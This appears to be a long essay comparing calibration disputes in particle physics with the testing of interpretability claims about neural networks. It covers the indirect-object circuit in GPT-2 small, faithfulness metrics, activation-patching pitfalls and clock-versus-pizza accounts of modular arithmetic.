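E1A faced a small version of the regress. The original detector gave a ratio of 0.29 and the rebuilt one 0.05, and the team could not tell from the ratio which detector was working. Galison describes a plot by Sulak that showed muonless events becoming rarer towards the back of the detector. Hadrons from events at the back may have been getting through the steel and being counted as muons, or wide-angle muons from events at the front may have been escaping. Sulak left "the conclusions to the reader!" The team resolved the problem by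 studying the hadrons separately, which let it learn how the detector behaved without assuming an answer about neutral currents.

Boyd makes this the general answer to Collins. A useful calibration relies on a signal other than the one the experiment is looking for, so it need not be circular. It does rely on earlier procedures that scientists have accepted provisionally and may have to revise in light of later results. The regress therefore ends in assumptions that could be wrong but are distinct from the claim under test.

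The physicist Morpurgo's search for free quarks shows the difference. He was looking for particles with a third or two thirds of the electron's charge, and at first his apparatus gave every value in between. He widened the gap between its plates until it gave only whole multiples of the electron's charge, and reported that he had found no free quarks. Pickering sees an experimenter adjusting his apparatus until it agreed with a theory that he was willing to accept, which is uncomfortably close to what Einstein and de Haas did. But experiments since Millikan's had established that ordinary matter carries whole charges, so Morpurgo was tuning to a known result in order to look for rare exceptions. Einstein and de Haas tuned to the number that they were supposed to be measuring. (Morpurgo's adjustment would still be a worry if it could have hidden a genuine third of a charge, and another physicist,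 Fairbank, later claimed to have found some.)

Calibration does not answer every question Collins put to Galison in his review. Collins asked who decides which tests are reasonable, whether directness means the same to everyone, and what happens to people who refuse to be persuaded. He also wondered whether high-energy physics simply has no lasting dissenters, perhaps because of its big teams. In his work on neutral currents, Galison argues that disputes that used to go on between laboratories now happen within large experiments, where subgroups check one another's backgrounds before publication. So dissent may be as common as ever in such teams, but outsiders are less likely to hear of it.

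### Old experiments with new meanings

The end of an experiment does not fix what physicists will take it to have shown. Einstein and de Haas's iron cylinder still turns, but physicists now attribute most of the turning to spin. Patton (2011), in *Reconsidering Experiments*, follows a longer series of reinterpretations. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau split sunlight into two rays and sent them through tubes of flowing water, one with the current and the other against it. The interference pattern shifted, so the water's motion had changed the speed of the light. If water has a refractive index *n* and flows at speed *v*, the light gains

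*v*(1 − 1/*n*²),

which is about 43 percent of the water's speed.

Physicists then believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. Fizeau wanted to know whether moving matter carries the ether along fully, partly or not at all. He concluded that it carries it partly, but found the idea so strange that he asked for more proof. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley repeated the experiment in 1886 with a better instrument and concluded that the motion of matter does not affect the ether. In 1895 Hendrik Lorentz assumed a stationary ether and explained the shift by the way moving water refracts light. By 1905 Einstein had decided that the ether was superfluous, and his rule for adding speeds gives the same 43 percent without it.

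Patton argues that revisiting old experiments can reveal possibilities the experimenters never considered. Fizeau, for example, compared three accounts of how matter and ether interact but did not ask whether they interact at all. Patton also argues that experiments had not refuted Heinrich Hertz's 1890 theory, in which matter carries the ether along completely. That seems too generous to Hertz. Complete dragging would add the full speed of the moving water to that of the light, and Fizeau had already rejected it because his interference pattern shifted too little.

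## A circuit in GPT-2 small and the tests it has faced since 2022

Particle physicists took decades to agree on rules for when a claim has been tested enough. Researchers studying mechanisms in neural networks still had no such rules when Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They devised three tests and reported that the circuit did well on the first, failed the hardest part of the second and passed a lenient third. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, call it the most studied circuit in any language model.

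### The task and the 26 heads

In the task, called indirect object identification, the model has to finish a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Each sentence names two people and then repeats one of them, the subject. The correct continuation is the other person, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. The indirect object is named first in some sentences and second in others.

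A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted John's logit from Mary's. Each unit of this difference multiplies the odds of Mary over John by about 2.7. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49 percent, so about half of the probability went to words other than the two names.

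A model could solve the task by finding the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. To see whether GPT-2 small does this, Wang and colleagues used a method they named path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they fed one head's output from the second run to a single destination, such as the final scores, while holding the other heads at their original values. If the logit difference fell, that head directly influenced that destination. Ordinary activation patching would also have picked up the head's influence through other heads. The researchers first found the heads that act on the output, then the heads that act on those, and so on.

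They sorted the heads into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", look at the word after the first one and signal a repeat |
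| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, pick up the repeat signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end, look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little unless the name movers are missing, then move names in their place |

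The evidence for the name movers is good. They gave the indirect object 59 percent of their attention on average. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The function of the negative name movers is more of a guess, but they may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

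The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about which name occurs twice and one about where it first occurred. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues built altered sentences that reversed one signal or both, then patched the heads' outputs from these into the model's run on the original sentence. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both gave −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". General damage to the network would probably not have caused such a strong reversal.

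### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The first test was faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit alone does the task compared with the whole model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three different names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar of the sentence. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87 percent of the model's performance.

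A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a network has two identical routes to the answer and uses both, although either would be enough. An investigator who finds only one route will get a perfect score. The second test, completeness, is meant to catch this. The investigator removes the same set of heads, *K*, from the circuit and from the whole model, and compares what is left. If *F*(*C* \ *K*) is the circuit's average logit difference without *K*, and *F*(*M* \ *K*) is the model's, then

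|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|

should be small for every *K*. In the example, removing the known route leaves the circuit with nothing while the model carries on as before.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets gave small differences, and so did whole groups of heads. They then searched for sets that gave large differences by adding heads to *K* one at a time, each time choosing the head with the largest effect from a small random sample. This search found sets with differences as high as 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. One such set contained just four heads (2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7). The sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

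The third test, minimality, checks whether each head is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set *K* such that, with *K* already removed, removing the head as well changed the circuit's score. All 26 heads passed, but the smallest change was about 1 percent of the model's logit difference, and the researchers could choose any *K*. The test also ignores the direction of the change. Head 9.6 passed because removing it, with the other two name movers already gone, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, even though its proposed function is to promote the right name.

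A comparison with a smaller circuit shows why one test was not enough. Wang and colleagues assembled a naive circuit from 13 heads, half of those in the full circuit, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the naive circuit, but removing heads at random or group by group showed that it was less complete. The deliberate search found equally bad cases for both circuits.

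The search also left out the multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each layer has one alongside its attention heads, and it processes each position in the text separately. Removing any one MLP after the first made little difference, but removing all the later ones together made the model prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.1. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to later work, and skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

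### Heads that take over after an ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When they repeated path patching on the model without those heads, they found other heads performing the same function.

The backgrounds in the physics episodes mostly imitated an effect, whereas this one hides it. An investigator who had started by removing the three heads might have concluded from the 5 percent drop that they hardly mattered. A small drop is weak evidence against a component because removing it can change how the rest of the network works.

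Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed attention layers from language models and found that a later layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, but it can't be the general explanation.

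Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes while the models processed ordinary text. Self-repair occurred throughout, but it restored only part of the lost effect. The amount varied a great deal from one prompt to another, and sometimes the model overcorrected. They traced part of the self-repair to a rescaling step before the final scores, which can enlarge the remaining contributions when one disappears, and part to a small set of neurons that counteract the loss. Because the amount varies, self-repair cannot be subtracted as a fixed background, as one would subtract the count of a Geiger counter in an empty room.

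### One circuit with many scores

The 87 percent figure depends on how one measures it. Miller and colleagues listed six choices an investigator must make, such as what to put in place of a removed value, whether to remove a head's whole output or only some of its connections, and whether to do so at every word or only some. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

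Miller and colleagues then measured the indirect-object circuit in several ways. Its score rose substantially when they removed connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced the removed values with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, though for connections the fall could have been due to chance. It also fell when they removed a head's values at every word, instead of only at the words where the head had no claimed role in the circuit. They think that particular connections at particular words best represent the 2022 hypothesis. That version had a median score well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

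Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Here are invented logit differences for four sentences, with the ablation method held fixed.

| Sentence | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 110% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 400% |
| Average | 3.25 | 2.95 | 158% |

Averaging the logit differences first and then dividing gives the circuit a score of 2.95/3.25, or 91 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and averaging those gives 158 percent. The fourth sentence causes most of the gap, because the model hardly preferred either name there and so its percentage comes from dividing by a small number. The circuit misses the model's logit difference by 1.0, 0.4, 2.1 and 1.5 on the four sentences, an average of 1.25, which is 38 percent of the model's average logit difference. Neither score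 describes this typical error, and most of the misses cancel in the 91 percent because some are too high and others too low.

Wang and colleagues averaged first, which is more sensible. But Miller and colleagues found the same kind of spread in the real data, with a few sentences scoring tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences, and they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

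Some of the disagreement between methods arises because they test different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that a name is due, whereas replacing it with an average over other sentences about people keeps that information. A circuit tested by zeroing must therefore include the components that determine that a name comes next, while a circuit tested by averaging need not. Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a short program, so its mechanism was known in advance. One of its connections carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection broke the network, but swapping in its value from another input changed nothing, so whether the connection belongs to the true circuit depends on which treatment is used. Three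 automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined to match the treatment.

That argument covers zeros and averages well, but not the order of averaging or the finding that the score rises with the number of sentences averaged. The Fermilab team was measuring a ratio with one true value, and its result moved from 0.29 to 0.05 because the detector was at fault. The circuit's faithfulness score has no single true value until somebody specifies the ablation, so "87 percent" should be reported with the method used.

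### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

Investigators often want to study something smaller than a whole head or MLP. One fact, such as whether the subject came first or second, may correspond to a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. Investigators can patch the activation along that direction only. They can guess the direction or have a computer search for the one whose patch changes the model's answer most reliably in the intended way.

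Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can mislead, using a network that takes in a number *x* and returns it unchanged. The network turns *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because changing it would change the output, but it is always 0. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

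When the network processes 1, its three numbers are (1, 0, 1). Suppose an investigator patches in the value from an input of 5 along an equal mixture of the first two numbers. Those two numbers add up to 5 in the run on 5 and to 1 in the run on 1, so the patch adds 4, split equally, and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although neither patched number contributes to the output in an ordinary run. The disconnected number differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant number.

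There are many ways for this to happen in an MLP. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers at each position and compresses them to 768 before passing them on, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP of layer 8 for a direction that encodes the position of the names. This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and tested both directions on new sentences with different names and templates. In the table, a fall of 100 percent would mean that the model no longer preferred the right name on average.

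| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Sentences where the wrong name won |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers cannot read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

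The next two rows give reason to doubt that the direction in the MLP is a discovery. Most of its effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the entire MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the method has a large background of false positives.

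They saw the same pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. This may explain why researchers had been able to edit a fact in a model's weights at layers that did not seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method, and they regard such directions as ordinary facts about how networks represent things. They tried the test of removing the unreadable part on the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The test split it into an unreadable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the readable part alone moved the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so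 the test would have rejected the right answer.

The same calculation for the misleading mixture gives 2.6, so it does better on the test than the true carrier. Rescaling the readable parts to a standard length, which Wu and colleagues expected to make things worse, gives 5 for both directions. The test therefore cannot distinguish a good direction from a bad one in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues had conceded something close to this in a footnote, writing that the labels in the toy network are artificial because a different choice of axes swaps the roles.

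This weakens the test more than the finding. The results for the whole MLP and for random weights do not rely on splitting a direction into parts, and they are the best evidence that the model doesn't use the direction in layer 8. The MLP could still hold two copies of the position signal that normally cancel, but it would be odd for random weights to produce that.

Wu and colleagues also argued that a patch that flips the answer in 4.2 percent of cases is a failure to find anything, since their own success rates are routinely around 85 percent. That is a fair objection to treating the layer 8 direction as typical of the method. But the direction reflects no structure and still removes almost half of the logit difference, and investigators need to know about that kind of background. This is especially true because several components often share a job, so no single one would be expected to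 flip the answer.

### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied comparisons for six published circuits, which they treated as sets of connections. Three of their tests were strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
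- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the model's.
- Minimality: no connection should be superfluous.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues needed to know how much cutting an irrelevant connection changes the score. They added random paths to the circuit, cut one of the added connections and recorded the change, repeating this 10,000 times for the indirect-object circuit. Then they compared these changes with the effect of cutting each of the circuit's original connections. This is close to what the Gargamelle group did with its neutrons, since Shi and colleagues measured the background in the same network as the signal.

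The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests. It outperformed the model on only 24 percent of sentences, and Shi and colleagues could cut about 20 percent of its connections with little loss of faithfulness. Two circuits in compiled networks passed all three, as they should. None of the four circuits from trained networks passed the equivalence test, so that test does little to show which of them is better. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

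The looser tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. That is strong evidence that Wang and colleagues found something real, since almost any random circuit that large would contain most of the right connections by luck.

Removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size, but it also did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the removed values were replaced with values from a similar sentence with other names, but not when they were replaced with zeros. A likely reason is that a model whose every value comes from another sentence completes that sentence and favours neither Mary nor John, while what remains of a model without its circuit may favour the wrong name. Shi and colleagues concluded that the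 damage from removal cannot by itself establish a circuit's quality.

### Whether a new sample gives the same circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Researchers now mostly use programs that score every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the output of such a program as an estimate that would vary from one sample of inputs to another. A standard measure of this variation is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with 60 in common have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

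*Certified Circuits* (2026) summarizes the 2025 result that EAP-IG, a widely used program that estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of patching it, can return substantially different circuits from run to run, even on the same data. The paper's own remedy produced circuits that overlapped by more than 95 percent across random seeds, but it was tested on image classifiers, so it is unclear how well it would work on GPT-2.

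*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the original claim. For the indirect-object task and others, the study drew four samples of 1,000 sentences from a pool of about 10,000 and ran the search on each sample in GPT-2 small and three other models. A modified program, CEAP, found more stable circuits than EAP-IG with similar faithfulness, which suggests that part of the earlier variation came from the program, not the network. The study also found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately.

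That last result matters for the 2022 work, which averaged over 15 templates. The circuit of 26 heads may be a blend of several overlapping circuits, none of which uses every head. But the 2026 comparison is between sets of connections, and two sets can differ a good deal while connecting the same heads. Showing that the seven groups change with the template would require comparing the heads. A stable method can also be wrong, since a program with a consistent bias would return the same wrong circuit from every sample.

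### What still stands

The best-supported part of the 2022 claim is the end of the chain, where the S-inhibition heads send a position signal that directs the name movers' attention to the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found this signal by searching for a direction in the residual stream using only the model's answers. The direction they found closely resembled the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The similarity was 0.78, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and two random directions would score about 0.03. They also found that the S-inhibition heads write to this direction. The confirmation is not fully independent, because they used the account they were checking to decide where to search and what counted as readable.

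Wang and colleagues also used the idea that the model looks for repeated names to predict, correctly, that repeating both names would confuse it. When they named Mary a second time, by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives her something, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the share was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. The result is better evidence that the model detects repeats than it is for the role of any particular head.

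The list of 26 heads has held up less well as a complete and minimal account. Its completeness was already in doubt in 2022, and the 2024 tests found superfluous connections. The choice of backup heads was partly arbitrary, since Wang and colleagues took the eight whose effect exceeded 2 percent. It is still unclear what role the MLPs play and whether the circuit is the same for every template.

The claim is also narrower than the name of the task suggests, because the circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John but not why it sometimes chooses neither. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still describes the task in terms of name movers and S-inhibition heads, and it reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 percent of such prompts right. The model prefers the wrong name to the right one in less than 1 percent of the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, so most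 of its failures are probably cases in which it continues with some other word.

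## Small networks that do modular arithmetic: rival accounts of one algorithm

One problem with the GPT-2 circuit was that its score depended on which sentences the investigators happened to write, since nobody can list every sentence in which one person gives something to another. Modular addition doesn't have this problem. It is the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 at 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, each with one right answer, and a computer can run the network on all of them.

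The main network they studied is also tiny, with one layer, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons (a neuron is one of the numbers an MLP computes). Investigators also know roughly what to look for, because there are familiar ways to add on a circle. Even for some other modular operations, no analytical algorithm is available to compare a network with, as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out. If researchers can't agree on a mechanism here, it is hard to see how they would agree on one in a language model.

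### Addition by rotation

Suppose the numbers 0 to *P* − 1 sit around a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The whole number *k* is the frequency. If *k* is 1, neighbouring numbers sit side by side, and if *k* is 14, each number sits 14 places on from the one before. On the account of Nanda and colleagues, the network first turns each input into its position on a few such circles, which means the sine and cosine of its angle. It then combines the two positions:

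cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

To score each possible answer *c*, the network rotates back from the angle *w*(*a* + *b*) by *wc*, which gives cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), and adds up these values over all its frequencies *w*.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *P*, so every cosine in the sum is 1. If *P* is prime, every cosine for a wrong answer is less than 1. Here are the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7, using frequencies 1 and 2.

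| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 1, would have scored only 0.38 more than the next-highest answer. With two, it scores 1.60 more. Extra frequencies matter much more at larger moduli. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

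### The evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues trained the networks on 30 percent of the pairs. The networks soon got those right, but they did badly on the rest and started to answer them correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed learning "grokking".

In the trained network, the table that converts inputs into lists of numbers had noticeable weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts used five of those. The final step, from neurons to scores, depended almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, cos *w*(*a* + *b*) or sin *w*(*a* + *b*) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variation in the neurons' activity.

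Nanda and colleagues then replaced the numbers the network computes with the ones their account predicts, and measured the loss. Loss is a measure of error that falls towards zero as the network becomes more confident in right answers. A network that guessed evenly among the 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

| What they changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in a single frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
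| Kept only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replaced the scores with the best-fitting sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Removed the ten directions | 5.27 |

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the GPT-2 circuit. The GPT-2 claim was about which heads matter and roughly what each does. Here the claim includes a formula for what the parts compute, so investigators can replace the real values with the formula's. They found that the network did slightly better without whatever the formula leaves out. Because they could use every pair of inputs, they could not have made the result look better by choosing favorable examples.

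Most of the table, though, concerns the end of the calculation. The identities require the network to multiply cos *wa* by cos *wb*, but its neurons are not built to multiply. Each applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Nanda and colleagues found that two attention heads and most neurons behave approximately like the required products. This did not settle whether similar networks also multiply.

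### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, like Nanda's, and the other used fixed attention that weighted every position equally. Both placed the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly, but they computed the answer from the circles in different ways.

Ordinary attention can multiply, because a head computes its shares from the input and then multiplies other values by them. The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the rotation method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Fixed attention can only add the two positions together, and the sum points the same way as the midpoint between them. That midpoint is

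cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. For example, modulo 7, the pairs (3, 5), (4, 4) and (2, 6) all add up to 1. With frequency 1, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, at 0.62 of the radius. The midpoint of 4 and 4 is on the rim in the same direction, and the midpoint of 2 and 6 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 0.22 of the radius. To answer correctly, the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza, since the lines cut the disc into slices.

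The pizza needs no multiplication, only absolute values, which a network can make from two ReLUs. If *t* is the angle of the midpoint, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and that is roughly the cosine the network needs. The score for an answer becomes

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is the clock's score with an extra factor. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores of 2.00 for the right answer and 0.40 for the runners-up fall to 0.85 and 0.34. The answer is the same, so checking answers can't reveal which method produced it.

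The factor is close to zero when the two inputs sit almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs opposite on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, it answered 32.8 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three. The network with ordinary attention answered every problem correctly with three circles.

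The extra factor also affects the scores. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the right answer's score depends on the gap between the inputs. They got 0.85 for ordinary attention and 0.17 for fixed attention. They also checked whether a small change to either input had the same effect on the scores, as it should if only the sum of the positions matters. It nearly always did in the fixed-attention network, but this is weaker evidence because fixed attention adds the positions together almost by design.

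When they isolated a circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75 percent. Someone who had thought only of the clock might well have taken 75 percent for a partial success and attributed the rest to noise.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured how far this kind of evidence can mislead, using artificial score tables built by known methods. The clock's formulas explained 81 percent of the variation in a pure pizza table, and the pizza's explained 81 percent of a pure clock table. The study therefore measured how much the pizza's formulas add to the share of variation explained once the clock's are included. They added 0.19 for the artificial pizza, 0.001 for noise, and never more than 0.0012 for networks trained to add modulo 31 under several learning rules. Those networks look like clocks,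 and the comparison with tables of known origin makes that much more credible than a high percentage alone would.

These results limited how far the 2023 claim about Nanda's network, which has ordinary attention, extends, but did not overturn it. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary, and found that the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. Some networks may use both methods at once, on different circles.

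Many networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on the pairs kept out of training, only 34 percent had embeddings that met a strict standard for being circular. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 percent. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze in detail later. Testing a network on every input removes the uncertainty from sampling inputs but not the uncertainty from sampling networks, so finding a clock in one network is little evidence about the next. The circles are not limited to transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, and confirmed by altering the weights that the network's accuracy depends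 on the frequencies the algorithm uses.

### Shuffling cards: matrices or cosets

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each one. The 120 shuffles of five cards also form a group. Doing one shuffle after another is equivalent to some single shuffle, and the order matters, unlike in addition. A network can learn to name the combined shuffle for all 14,400 pairs, and an investigator can again test every one.

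Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine group elements by multiplying matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix, and uses the sum of the diagonal entries as the score for *c*. The sum is largest when the final matrix is the identity, which happens when *c* is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so Nanda's algorithm is a special case.

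The evidence looked much like Nanda's. In a network trained on the shuffles, two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the scores. One records only whether a shuffle is odd or even, and the other, the "standard" one, uses 4 × 4 matrices. The tables for the inputs used 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, exactly matching the 16 entries of the larger matrix and the one entry of the smaller. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the neurons' values with the entries of the combined shuffle's matrices, the loss fell by 70 percent. Networks trained on seven groups followed the same pattern, though the representations they used varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

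Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, and that each value belonged to a coset. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all shuffles that move a card from one given position to another.

One of their example neurons can be read as a check on whether the card that starts in position 1 ends in position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position *m*. The second moves whatever is in some position *n* to position 5. The card gets there exactly when *m* = *n*. The neuron gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value for *m* from the value for *n*. The result is zero when the positions match and nonzero otherwise. Because the ReLU discards negative results, a second neuron with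 the signs reversed is needed to detect the other half of the mismatches. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, the network can identify any shuffle.

When Stander and colleagues reversed the sign of one input's values, accuracy fell to zero, and when they reversed both it stayed at 100 percent, as it should if all that matters is whether the values cancel. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron detect every mismatch, and the network's average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Changing a network's activation function would normally be expected to damage it, and the matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement.

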